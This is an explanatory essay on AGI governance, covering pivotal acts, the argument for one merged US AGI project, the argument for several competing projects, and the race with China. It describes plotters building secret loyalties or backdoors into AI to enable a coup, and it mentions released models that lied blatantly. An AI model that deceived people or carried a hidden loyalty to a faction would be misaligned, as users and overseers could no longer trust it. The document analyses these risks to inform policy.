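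Herd hopes for a temporary moratorium. Afterward, he wants the first controllers to use their obedient AGI to work out how to give an AI good values, and then to launch a sovereign superintelligence before a sociopath gains control of the AGI. That launch might be permanent. One reader objected to it because people disagree about which values are correct and nobody can foresee all the side effects, just as nobody expected the industrial revolution to change the climate. The reader wanted humans to be able to reverse any plan, and was more hopeful about an AI that takes instructions, for example from a UN commission. But somebody would remain in command of such an AI as long as it existed.

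### How much time the act would buy

A pivotal act is supposed to give humanity time to think. Thomas Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, doubts that the people in charge would use that time. His thought experiment makes assumptions extremely favorable to the plan. A group of people have been enhancing their own intelligence, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They then build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from every competing project, and keeps them calm and sane for as long as they like. They can launch a sovereign AI by majority vote, and they can take away the votes of members harmed by an enhancement.

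Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may lose their votes. Even if nobody finds out, the next round of enhancement will probably produce still more capable people with other values. The newly enhanced members' best chance of influencing the sovereign AI is to have it launched soon. They are also the most advanced minds in existence and probably very persuasive. They could truthfully warn the others that a later generation might hide a change in its values, and talk them into launching an existing design that nobody has studied properly.

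Such a design might contain a terrible flaw. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which simulated delegates negotiate on behalf of everyone alive. This version gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and their influence grows with the amount of harm they want to do. The flaw went unnoticed for many years, even though the proposal was fairly well known.

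Cederborg also gives a version with ordinary voters. Suppose the limited AI will launch a sovereign only if two-thirds of voters approve. One side has that majority today, but its share shrinks every year. Its supporters then have a reason to hold the vote now, even if they would prefer to study the design longer.

The scenario with the enhanced people is contrived, and Cederborg admits that each detail makes it less likely. But he is answering people who are confident that there will be plenty of time later to study what a sovereign AI should aim for, so he needs only one believable way for that time to run out. The voters' version is quite believable. Governments that expect to lose an election often hurry to pass laws. Their successors can repeal those laws, but they couldn't count on being able to remove a sovereign AI.

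One commenter objected to Cederborg's use of "pivotal act" in the original title, saying that an act isn't pivotal unless it gains ample time. Another pointed to Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might fail to solve alignment. Cederborg changed the title anyway. If the first commenter were right, nobody could know whether an act was pivotal until long after it happened, because the answer would depend on how the people who carried it out got along.

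### Case by case

The table applies the five tests to four possible pivotal acts and to a single strike on the world's GPUs, whose effects would be too short-lived for it to count as a pivotal act. The entries for uploads and enhancement assume that all participants have consented.

| Act | Coercion | Breadth | Duration | Reversibility | Capacity to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying all GPUs once | Yes, of everyone who owns or relies on one | One kind of property, though much else depends on it | Until factories replace the chips | The chips are replaceable, but any lives lost are not | Very great at the moment of the strike |
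| Preventing new GPUs indefinitely | Yes, continuously | One law, enforced by watching the whole world | No fixed end | Only if the enforcers agree | Yes |
| Uploading researchers | None at first | None at first | As long as the uploads keep their lead | Others could switch them off early on, perhaps not later | Could grow very quickly |
| Enhancing human intelligence | Little, though children can't consent to it | Little | Lifelong | Not for the people enhanced | Small if many people have access, larger if only a few do |
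| A treaty banning AGI | Of companies, and of any state that others force to comply | One technology | As long as its members support it | Members can amend it or leave | Shared among governments |

Destroying every GPU once would be an enormous crime, and it would harm hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. But if the team then did nothing more, it would not be governing anybody. It would also have achieved very little, because factories could make more GPUs.

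If the team prevented new GPUs indefinitely, it would be seizing control of the world. Even if it enforced only that one rule, and for excellent reasons, people everywhere would live under an authority they hadn't chosen and couldn't remove. Yudkowsky's own example would also require such control, because his machines would have to melt new GPUs as well as old ones. He says he wouldn't actually carry it out, but any act that stops all rival projects by force and keeps them stopped would amount to seizing control.

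Whether uploading researchers amounts to seizing control depends on what the uploads do. Fifty volunteers working on alignment theory inside a sealed computer would control nobody. But within months they would do thousands of years more thinking than everyone else, and the computer's owner could put them to work on weapons instead. In Rob Bensinger's version, the uploads police the world's AGI projects, so they would do the same job as the team that prevents new GPUs.

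The peaceful version may also come too late. A computer that can run human minds shows that machines can do at least as much as people, so some of Critch's readers expected AI better than humans to exist already by then. One of them thought a limited AI could design very fast computers for the uploads, and that the neuroscience would be harder. If uploads arrive after dangerous AI, somebody else will have to hold the dangerous projects back first.

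Making people more intelligent is the clearest example of a pivotal act that isn't a takeover. Nobody has to obey the people who develop the method or change how they live. But if the enhanced people are children who must first grow up, something else has to delay AI for a long time. Arbital reserves the word "pivotal" for enhancement that makes the best people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and treats a gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120 as only a borderline case. The enhancement that most clearly qualifies as pivotal is therefore also the most likely to give a small group a great advantage over everyone else.

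A treaty would be a pivotal act in Habryka's broad sense, and he says MIRI is still working on one in the form of an international ban. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) says its objective is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI could not seize control this way, because it can only persuade, and the governments that signed would keep their armies and their right to change the terms. But a country that the others forced to comply would have much less reason to see the treaty as voluntary, and its citizens might well say that someone had taken control of them.

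## The case for a single US AGI project

A private team that tried to stop every rival AGI project would probably have to deal with its own government first. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development whatever anyone else plans, and wants it to start early enough to do the job well. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He published his 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, but warned that it relied heavily on speculation.

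### Why the government would step in

Aschenbrenner calls the government effort "the Project". In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*, he presents it mainly as a prediction and secondarily as a recommendation. He thinks superintelligence will probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. In his chapter summaries for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he writes that the free world's survival will be at stake. A government that believed this would hardly leave the technology to a startup, which Aschenbrenner compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

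Few officials talked this way in 2024, but he doesn't count that against his prediction. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP to deal with COVID-19. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, also started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

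Aschenbrenner expects the response to AGI to be just as late and clumsy, and then enormous. The trigger might be an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He estimated that the Project would start between late 2026 and 2028.

These precedents show that a frightened government can move fast, but they are weaker evidence that it would merge the companies involved. During the pandemic the US government paid several competing companies to develop vaccines and left them separate. It could treat AI developers the same way.

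### What the Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expects the Project to be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud computing companies, perhaps set up through defense contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It needn't involve literal nationalization, with AI researchers on the military payroll, though he doesn't rule that out. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

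He also wants Congress to act as a check. Neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. He suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. He points out that his plan gives companies an unusually large role for a technology this dangerous. Private companies make components for American nuclear weapons, but they can't legally possess a finished weapon.

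Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used technology from its long-range bombers in the 707 airliner. The government would keep control of military uses and enforce safety rules on civilian ones.

Aschenbrenner wants close allies to join, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and other NATO members. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to develop nuclear weapons together and not to use them against anyone without each other's consent. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition wouldn't attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dangerous uses.

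### Security, command and time for safety

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify the Project. Anyone who copies a model's trained parameters has the model, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect them from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified information, and armed protection for data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up such a program, argues that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories already. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

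Aschenbrenner also objects to private command of superintelligence. He thinks the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need employees' help because AI would be doing most of their work. An unvetted employee might also take control unnoticed. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk, or the board of some nonprofit, in command of the nuclear arsenal. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should command the military, and he thinks the same rule should apply to superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon at first. He therefore considers leaving it to private companies the radical proposal.

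Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that developers may need to pause when they can't tell whether their latest system is safe, but a company that pauses may fall behind its competitors. He wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving such problems. Suppose the top three American companies are two months apart, and the best foreign project is ten months behind the leader. The leading company can pause for only two months before a domestic competitor catches up. If the three merged, they could pause for up to ten months before the foreign project caught up.

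This is probably the best safety argument for merging, because it doesn't require officials to understand AI better than the companies do, only to be willing to wait. But it depends on the project having a real lead, and the short lag of open-weight models suggests that any lead may be small. A merged project would also have to resist the pressure to use all of its lead to get further ahead.

Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for the period he imagines, a year in which the situation changes every week. In his scenario, safety tests on the newest system are ambiguous and a three-month delay might settle the question, but then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. Somebody would have to decide what to do without good data. He isn't confident that a government project would decide well, but he thinks leaving such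 decisions to startups is close to just praying.

### Why trust the government?

Aschenbrenner answers people who fear that a government would abuse superintelligence by arguing that it already has the means to do terrible things. He says the US military could kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, but is restrained by laws, courts, elections and habits such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. These restraints have held up for hundreds of years. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions over newly designed ones.

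The AI companies' own institutions have a much shorter record. Aschenbrenner says that their special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He is presumably thinking of OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. He also doesn't think competition between companies would protect the public, and argues by analogy that Americans don't keep their government's nuclear weapons in check by giving several private companies their own.

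The comparison with companies is persuasive, because a chief executive with superintelligence would face far fewer formal limits than a president. It is less clear that the existing checks on a president would still work once superintelligence exists, since they could replace disobedient generals with obedient AI. Aschenbrenner himself writes that hardly anyone has worked out how checks and balances would operate inside the Project.

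### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal. Congress created the Commission in 2000, and it advises lawmakers on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, which contains 32 recommendations on subjects including biotechnology and cheap imported goods.

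The Commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition comes close to what most researchers call superintelligence. It wants Congress to do two specific things:

- Let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund them.
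- Direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the government move urgent defense orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, neither measure would merge any companies. The government could contract with five competing laboratories and let them race one another as well as China. The recommendation also includes no budget and doesn't cover alignment or who would command the finished AGI, which take up much of Aschenbrenner's argument.

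Congress was free to ignore the advice, and there is no public sign that it set up or funded such a program in the following two years.

### How close this comes to a pivotal act

Aschenbrenner's plan has much the same outline as the one MIRI described in 2017. In both, one careful project builds AGI first, uses its lead to get through the most dangerous period, and keeps others from causing a catastrophe. He wants the Project to develop tools for shutting down rogue superintelligences from careless projects elsewhere, and he wants American leadership to create a nonproliferation regime and enforce it if necessary. A government that could do all this would be able to carry out a pivotal act, and enforcing the regime on countries that refused to join would count as one as most people understand the term.

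MIRI wanted a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the abilities needed for a few limited jobs. Aschenbrenner's Project would instead run about a hundred million AGIs to speed up AI research, and would soon produce systems vastly smarter than any person. It would then use them to rebuild the US armed forces and strengthen the country's defenses against hacking and biological weapons. By MIRI's reasoning, such systems would be far more dangerous to build than a minimal AGI.

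Unlike MIRI's imagined team, the Project would also have the authority of an elected government. Courts could hear complaints against it and voters could replace the people in charge, as long as those institutions kept working. Many thousands of people would take part, and allied governments could object from inside the Project.

The two plans also have different purposes. MIRI wanted its team to act for the common good of humanity and then leave the long-run future to everyone. Aschenbrenner wants the Project to defend the United States and its allies, and offers other countries benefits partly so that they won't build their own superintelligence. He thinks an American victory would also be good for the rest of the world. People outside the coalition would have to trust it to keep its promises once it was strong enough to break them.

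### What the government has actually done

As of early December 2026, the US government has not announced any project to build AGI, and the leading developers are still separate companies. Some government programs sound like the Project but do something else.

The Genesis Mission sounds the most like a single US AGI project. President Trump called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project in his executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The order directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science out of federal data, supercomputers and automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in areas such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. By December 18 it had signed agreements with 24 organizations, according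 to Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI*. The mission centralizes federal data and computing for scientists, not AGI development, and the order never mentions AGI.

In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that it directs officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting the most advanced models from theft. This is a small step toward the security that Aschenbrenner wants, but companies can decline. The memorandum also calls for faster purchasing of models from multiple vendors, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Buying from several companies helps keep them all in business, so this part of the memorandum works against a single project.

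That summer, Trump moved closer to nationalization by proposing that the government take financial stakes in AI companies on behalf of the public. OpenAI offered 5% of itself, worth about $42.6 billion, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had suggested the other leading companies do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% stake. No legal mechanism for the idea existed when Stan (2026) described it in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

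A 5% stake would give the government money but little control, and wouldn't bring any research teams together. If the government owned half of every leading company, as Sanders proposes, it might be able to make them share their work or merge. His proposal could therefore do the most of all these ideas to centralize AGI development.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves every company in charge of its own AI, which is nearly the opposite of the Project. The signatories did allow that it might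 later make sense to turn the promises into law.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers and religious groups. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among its members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so it may centralize decisions about AI policy in the White House. But Trump's announcement did not give it a laboratory, a data center or control over the companies that have them.

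It would be very hard for the government to merge several of the world's most closely watched companies without anyone noticing, though it could be doing more in secret. The June memorandum has a classified annex, and the Manhattan Project shows how much a government can hide. On October 30 the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still calling for nationalization. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction, which is also Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

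## The case for keeping several AGI projects

Some researchers think the leading AI companies should stay separate. The fullest argument is in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, updated in March 2025. They define centralizing as merging all the western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In practice "western" means American, because they expect only the US and China to have serious AGI developers in time.

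A merger would also affect the race with China and the risk that someone steals the models, but Davidson and Hadshar think these effects could be good or bad. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power.

### What a merger would remove

A single project would have more money, chips and researchers than any of the companies it replaced, and no rivals. Rival developers have the expertise to notice a competitor's wrongdoing and a commercial reason to publicize it. Suppose a company secretly trained its AI to favor the company's owners whenever it gave political advice. Engineers at other companies could test the model, find the pattern and publish it, and their employers might win some of the company's customers. After a merger, most of those engineers would work for the project they would need to expose. The project would also have less reason to prove that its AI served the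 public, because its customers couldn't switch to a competitor.

A merger would also give everyone else less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner and at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best system to itself for years without losing business. Davidson and Hadshar expect later systems to give people new abilities, so going without those systems would be a much bigger loss than having to use an older chatbot. A newspaper or opposition party with weak AI would find it very hard to scrutinize a government that has the best systems.

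In the LessWrong discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one reader thought that waiting a few more years for the benefits of AGI was a trivial concern compared with totalitarianism. Hadshar replied that a massive imbalance of power, even a brief one, makes totalitarianism more likely.

Finally, a merger would bring AGI developers closer to the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect the US government to work closely with AGI projects however many there are, but the President could not be as close to five projects as to one. A single project would get more of the government's attention and other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

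### How this makes a coup easier

A group trying to overpower everyone else needs AI that others don't have. The leaders of a single project would have no competitors to keep up with, so they could withhold their best system without arousing suspicion.

The plotters might also build a secret loyalty into the AI, as Dr. Reeves does in Davidson's story. The AI's advice might subtly favor the plotters or, in a stronger form, the AI might have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it obey them. Davidson and Hadshar think such loyalties would probably be easier to install unnoticed in a single project, because fewer independent people would have the skill to find them. If the army in the story could have bought AI from a second developer of equal ability, Reeves would have had to corrupt that developer's systems as well, or hope that its engineers never examined his.

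Closer ties to the government matter most when the plotter is already in office. A president who wanted to stay in power after losing an election might need help from the heads of several AI companies, any of whom could refuse and warn the public. With a single project, the president would have to persuade only one person, perhaps a presidential appointee. Davidson and Hadshar add that if AI were causing explosive growth at the time, a coup in the United States could lead to a permanent dictatorship or even control of the world.

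Davidson and Hadshar also mention two considerations in favor of a merger. Fierce competition can make secret loyalties easier to install, because it gives chief executives an excuse to skip proper checks. And if separate American companies would get far enough ahead of China for the United States to dominate the world, a slow, bureaucratic merger might leave power more evenly divided between the two countries. They give the second consideration little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

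Concentrated power could do harm even without a coup. If fewer people have a say, humanity will probably explore fewer kinds of future. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that one organization might permanently build in values that much of the world rejects. It also predicts intense competition for the top positions, which often favors ruthless people. A project founded by decent people could therefore end up with very different leaders.

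### How confident the authors are

Davidson and Hadshar's strongest claim is that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad", and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

That guess depends on several disputed judgments. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could regulate the worst effects of racing between American companies and help several of them protect their models. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, or that regulation will fail, could accept everything they say about power and still want a merger. So could someone who knew how to design a project that nobody could abuse, though Davidson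 and Hadshar hadn't seen a convincing plan for one.

Davidson and Hadshar think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be a monopoly run by a few people with great influence over the government, or it could be accountable and give many companies access to its AI. With several projects, regulation could reliably prevent disasters or only waste the projects' time. They would rather work on improving both arrangements than push for either, for example by finding better ways to prevent secret loyalties.

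This is sensible advice, partly because outsiders may have more influence over the details than over the decision to centralize. One reader expected the President and a few close advisers to make that decision. They would then leave the design to officials who would be easier to reach and more willing to listen. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that both arrangements need a competent government to work well. A government that would run one project badly would probably also regulate several badly. Another reader had stopped weighing the benefits of a US project, expecting President Trump to put someone in charge who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them.

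### Is one project inevitable?

If AGI development will end up in one project anyway, it might be better to start building a good one now. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, accepts that one may be inevitable. Davidson and Hadshar agree that preparing early would make sense if a single project were inevitable, but they reject all three arguments they have heard that it is.

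The first is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. They answer that this depends on how much AGI earns as well as what it costs. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion in total to use it, two projects that split the revenue equally get $125 billion each, which leaves each with $25 billion after training costs. A third project would reduce each share to about $83 billion, and all three would lose money. In general, *n* equal projects can cover their training costs if total revenue is at least *n* times the cost of training one AGI.

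The example assumes that a second project doesn't reduce total revenue, but competition usually lowers prices. If revenue fell from $250 billion to $180 billion, each project would get $90 billion and lose $10 billion. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers pointed out that when several AI models are about equally good, companies have to charge close to what it costs to run them. That leaves little to pay for training, whereas a single project with a big lead could charge far more. The argument for two projects therefore works only if their combined revenue is still more than double one project's training cost once they compete.

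Even then, one project might be cheaper for society, because nobody would pay for the same training twice. Davidson and Hadshar reply that markets don't always lead to the cheapest arrangement, and that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost. Antitrust law also makes it hard to form a monopoly.

So far, rising costs haven't reduced the field to one developer. The OECD reported in 2026 that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price had grown from two to eight in three years. Developers usually stayed in that group for only a few months. Because the measure includes price, it doesn't show that eight developers could build the most powerful systems, and the OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

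The second argument is that one project will eventually use AI to speed up its own research and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson and Hadshar are very concerned about this, but they think good policy could make it very unlikely. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The leader could also be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also have to sell other developers the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

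These policies would keep the rivals close enough to prevent a decisive advantage, but only if the government imposed them competently and before the leader became strong enough to refuse. Selling parameters to other developers would also create more copies for thieves to steal, and every buyer would have to be trustworthy.

The last argument is that AGI matters too much to national security for the government to leave it alone. Davidson and Hadshar expect heavy government involvement but point out that it can work through defense contracts and partnerships with separate companies. One reader expects the government to take control of AGI projects before they transform the world, but not to merge them, because a merger would slow them down. Taking control might not require a new law, since an official could visit a company and ask to be kept informed, adding that the government would prefer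 not to take over.

If the government did want a merger, it might be able to force one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch make companies accept contracts for national defense. But the report warns that a central project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement. The government's plan to buy AI models from several suppliers also suggests that it may be content without a merger.

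### More projects, more chances of disaster

Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed an important argument for centralizing. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws and so a greater chance of drawing a misaligned AI, as in the earlier example of fourteen projects. If each project has an independent 5% risk of producing a misaligned AI, the risk that at least one of three projects does so is about 14%. Each of the three would have to cut its risk to about 1.7% for them to be as safe together as a single project with a 5% risk.

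Scher's argument doesn't require the projects to race. Racing would make things worse, because projects that cut corners are more likely to build misaligned AIs and projects that fear losing build new AIs more often. He also assumes that attack is easier than defense, so that one misaligned AGI does more harm than an aligned one can prevent. He notes that people die easily, that threats against their families can make them give up control, and that assassins have killed 8% of US presidents in office.

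He wants developers to inspect each AGI carefully, use any aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when they are confident about the next. A single project wouldn't automatically work this way. If it trained six dangerous systems in a year to stay ahead of China, it would take as many risks as six companies that trained one each. But a merger makes it easier to stop drawing, because fewer people have to agree. Hadshar accepted that one project would be much easier to stop than several.

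Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She is more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned AIs. Davidson suggested that a single responsible company might make the whole field safer. It could find a way to align AI and share the method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that careful development is profitable, which would leave other companies no excuse for being careless. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two in five chance of solving it.

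Suppose each AGI project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is only about 1%. Having five projects is therefore far better than having one if a single success is enough to protect everyone, but far worse if a single failure is enough to kill everyone.

Scher granted that one good project might be enough but thought this wasn't very likely. If they happened, he gave a shared alignment method a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, convincing evidence a 30% chance, and shared best practices a 20% chance. But he saw little sign that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson thinks a good project will help more than a bad one hurts for the next few years, but his answer is weakest for the period that worries Scher most, because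 he thinks this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that destroy the world.

They returned to the question in 2025, after several companies had released models that lied blatantly and people had used them anyway. Scher took this as a sign that customers won't reward safety much. Davidson agreed, but didn't expect an ordinary government project to do much better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

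By then Scher and Davidson were closer than their labels suggest. Scher had argued that regulation strong enough to work would amount to centralization, because somebody would decide who could train which models. Davidson uses "centralization" only when a single project trains the most advanced models. Requiring several companies to get a regulator's permission for each major step could give both men much of what they want. They would still disagree about whether to let the companies build superhuman AI.

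John Wentworth gave another reason to favor a merger. He thought it would probably slow AI progress massively and leave more time for safety. He compared this to fusion research, which he said moved quickly in the 1960s, when there were many projects, and then became extremely slow. In his account, supporters of one large reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another commenter thought fusion had instead been held back by the need for better magnets, materials and electronics. A co-author of the note called Wentworth's position reasonable but didn't want bureaucracy to cause the delay, because a less competent project might also do its safety work badly.

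### Would a few companies be much better?

Keeping the companies separate protects people less if they already hold most of the power. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) criticizes a handful of companies for increasingly deciding, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced AI. It proposes a public research effort with enough resources to compete with them.

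Some supporters of a merger draw the opposite conclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would eventually absorb the private projects. It accepts that this would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four projects to one, but notes that power is already heavily concentrated. It argues that the partnership would be more legitimate than private companies and better at safety and keeping out spies.

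A few companies could gain extreme power without a coup. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists a small number of developers capturing most of the economic value of AI as one way this could happen. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue but may no longer matter much, because an elite has vast AI workforces that can get around the usual checks. Those checks developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed.

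The companies may not stay evenly matched either. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another, but warns that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly in an intelligence explosion. If a company is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster, it will make as much progress as it used to make in 30 months before a rival reaches the same point. There would still be several projects, but one could be far more powerful than the rest.

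Separate companies can all be close to the same government. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) writes that the industry's "morally binding" accord with President Trump turned self-regulation into state policy, with no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Spencer Ackerman warns that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. He wants the government to seize the companies without bailing out their owners (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). Seizure would remove the owners, but it would also bring AI development even closer to the security agencies.

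Adam Thierer argues against government ownership or central management of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He points out that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for far-reaching political control. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but earlier technologies couldn't replace the soldiers and officials a dictator needs.

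Going from four companies to one would still make a large difference. An employee who discovers a secret loyalty in one company's AI can ask experts at the other three to confirm it, and the government can change suppliers if one company misbehaves. But these protections work only if the companies have similar abilities and don't all depend on the same people. Four companies that need the President's goodwill can still monitor one another, but they offer much less protection against the President.

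*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether a US national project would be one huge effort or have several distinct AI projects under its authority. Separate teams could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, but whoever commanded the national project could order them all to stop. An international project could divide that command among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, tentatively favors such a project, so concern about concentrated power doesn't always lead people to prefer competing companies.

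## Effects of a single project on the race with China and on theft of models

The danger of concentrated power might be worth accepting if a merger made everyone much safer in other ways. Supporters usually claim that a merged American project could get further ahead of China, which would let it slow down when its AI became dangerous, and that it could protect its models better from theft. Better security would also help it keep its lead, because a rival could catch up by stealing its model.

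### How a merger could lengthen the lead or lose it

Aschenbrenner wants American AI projects to merge, partly so that competition between them no longer limits how long each can pause. A merger could also lengthen the American lead over China. American companies divide their chips among rival projects that often repeat one another's work, and a merged project could pool the chips and progress faster. Forethought says the extra months of lead would be most valuable for a pause between human-level AI and superintelligence.

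Several things could cancel this gain. China might respond by merging its own developers. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and fewer teams would be trying different ideas. It might also be less well run than the best of several competitors. China could try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause, however big the lead.

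The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on these reactions. Each number is the months from today until a project has AI dangerous enough to justify a pause.

| | No merger | Merger goes well | Merger backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US project | Month 24 | Month 20 | Month 25 |
| Second US project | Month 26 | None | None |
| China | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 25 |
| Longest pause before a rival catches up | 2 months | 10 months | None |

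If the merger goes well, pooling the chips saves four months and China carries on as before. If it backfires, pooling still saves four months, but moving everyone to secure sites delays the work by three months and the loss of competing ideas delays it by another two. China responds by merging its own developers and saves five months, so the American lead disappears.

If the two companies don't merge, competition between them leaves only two months of the six-month lead over China usable for a pause. A law requiring both companies to pause together would make the other four months usable too, without a merger.

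Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China. This guess could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete, or if the United States manages the merger unusually well.

### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage over all others. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

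If the Chinese government understood all this, it would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might hack data centers or chip factories, or strike them with conventional missiles. It would have to do so before the project succeeded, because afterward its nuclear weapons might no longer protect it.

Even if the United States avoided a war, it could lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave very little time to develop new ways to control it. If the United States kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

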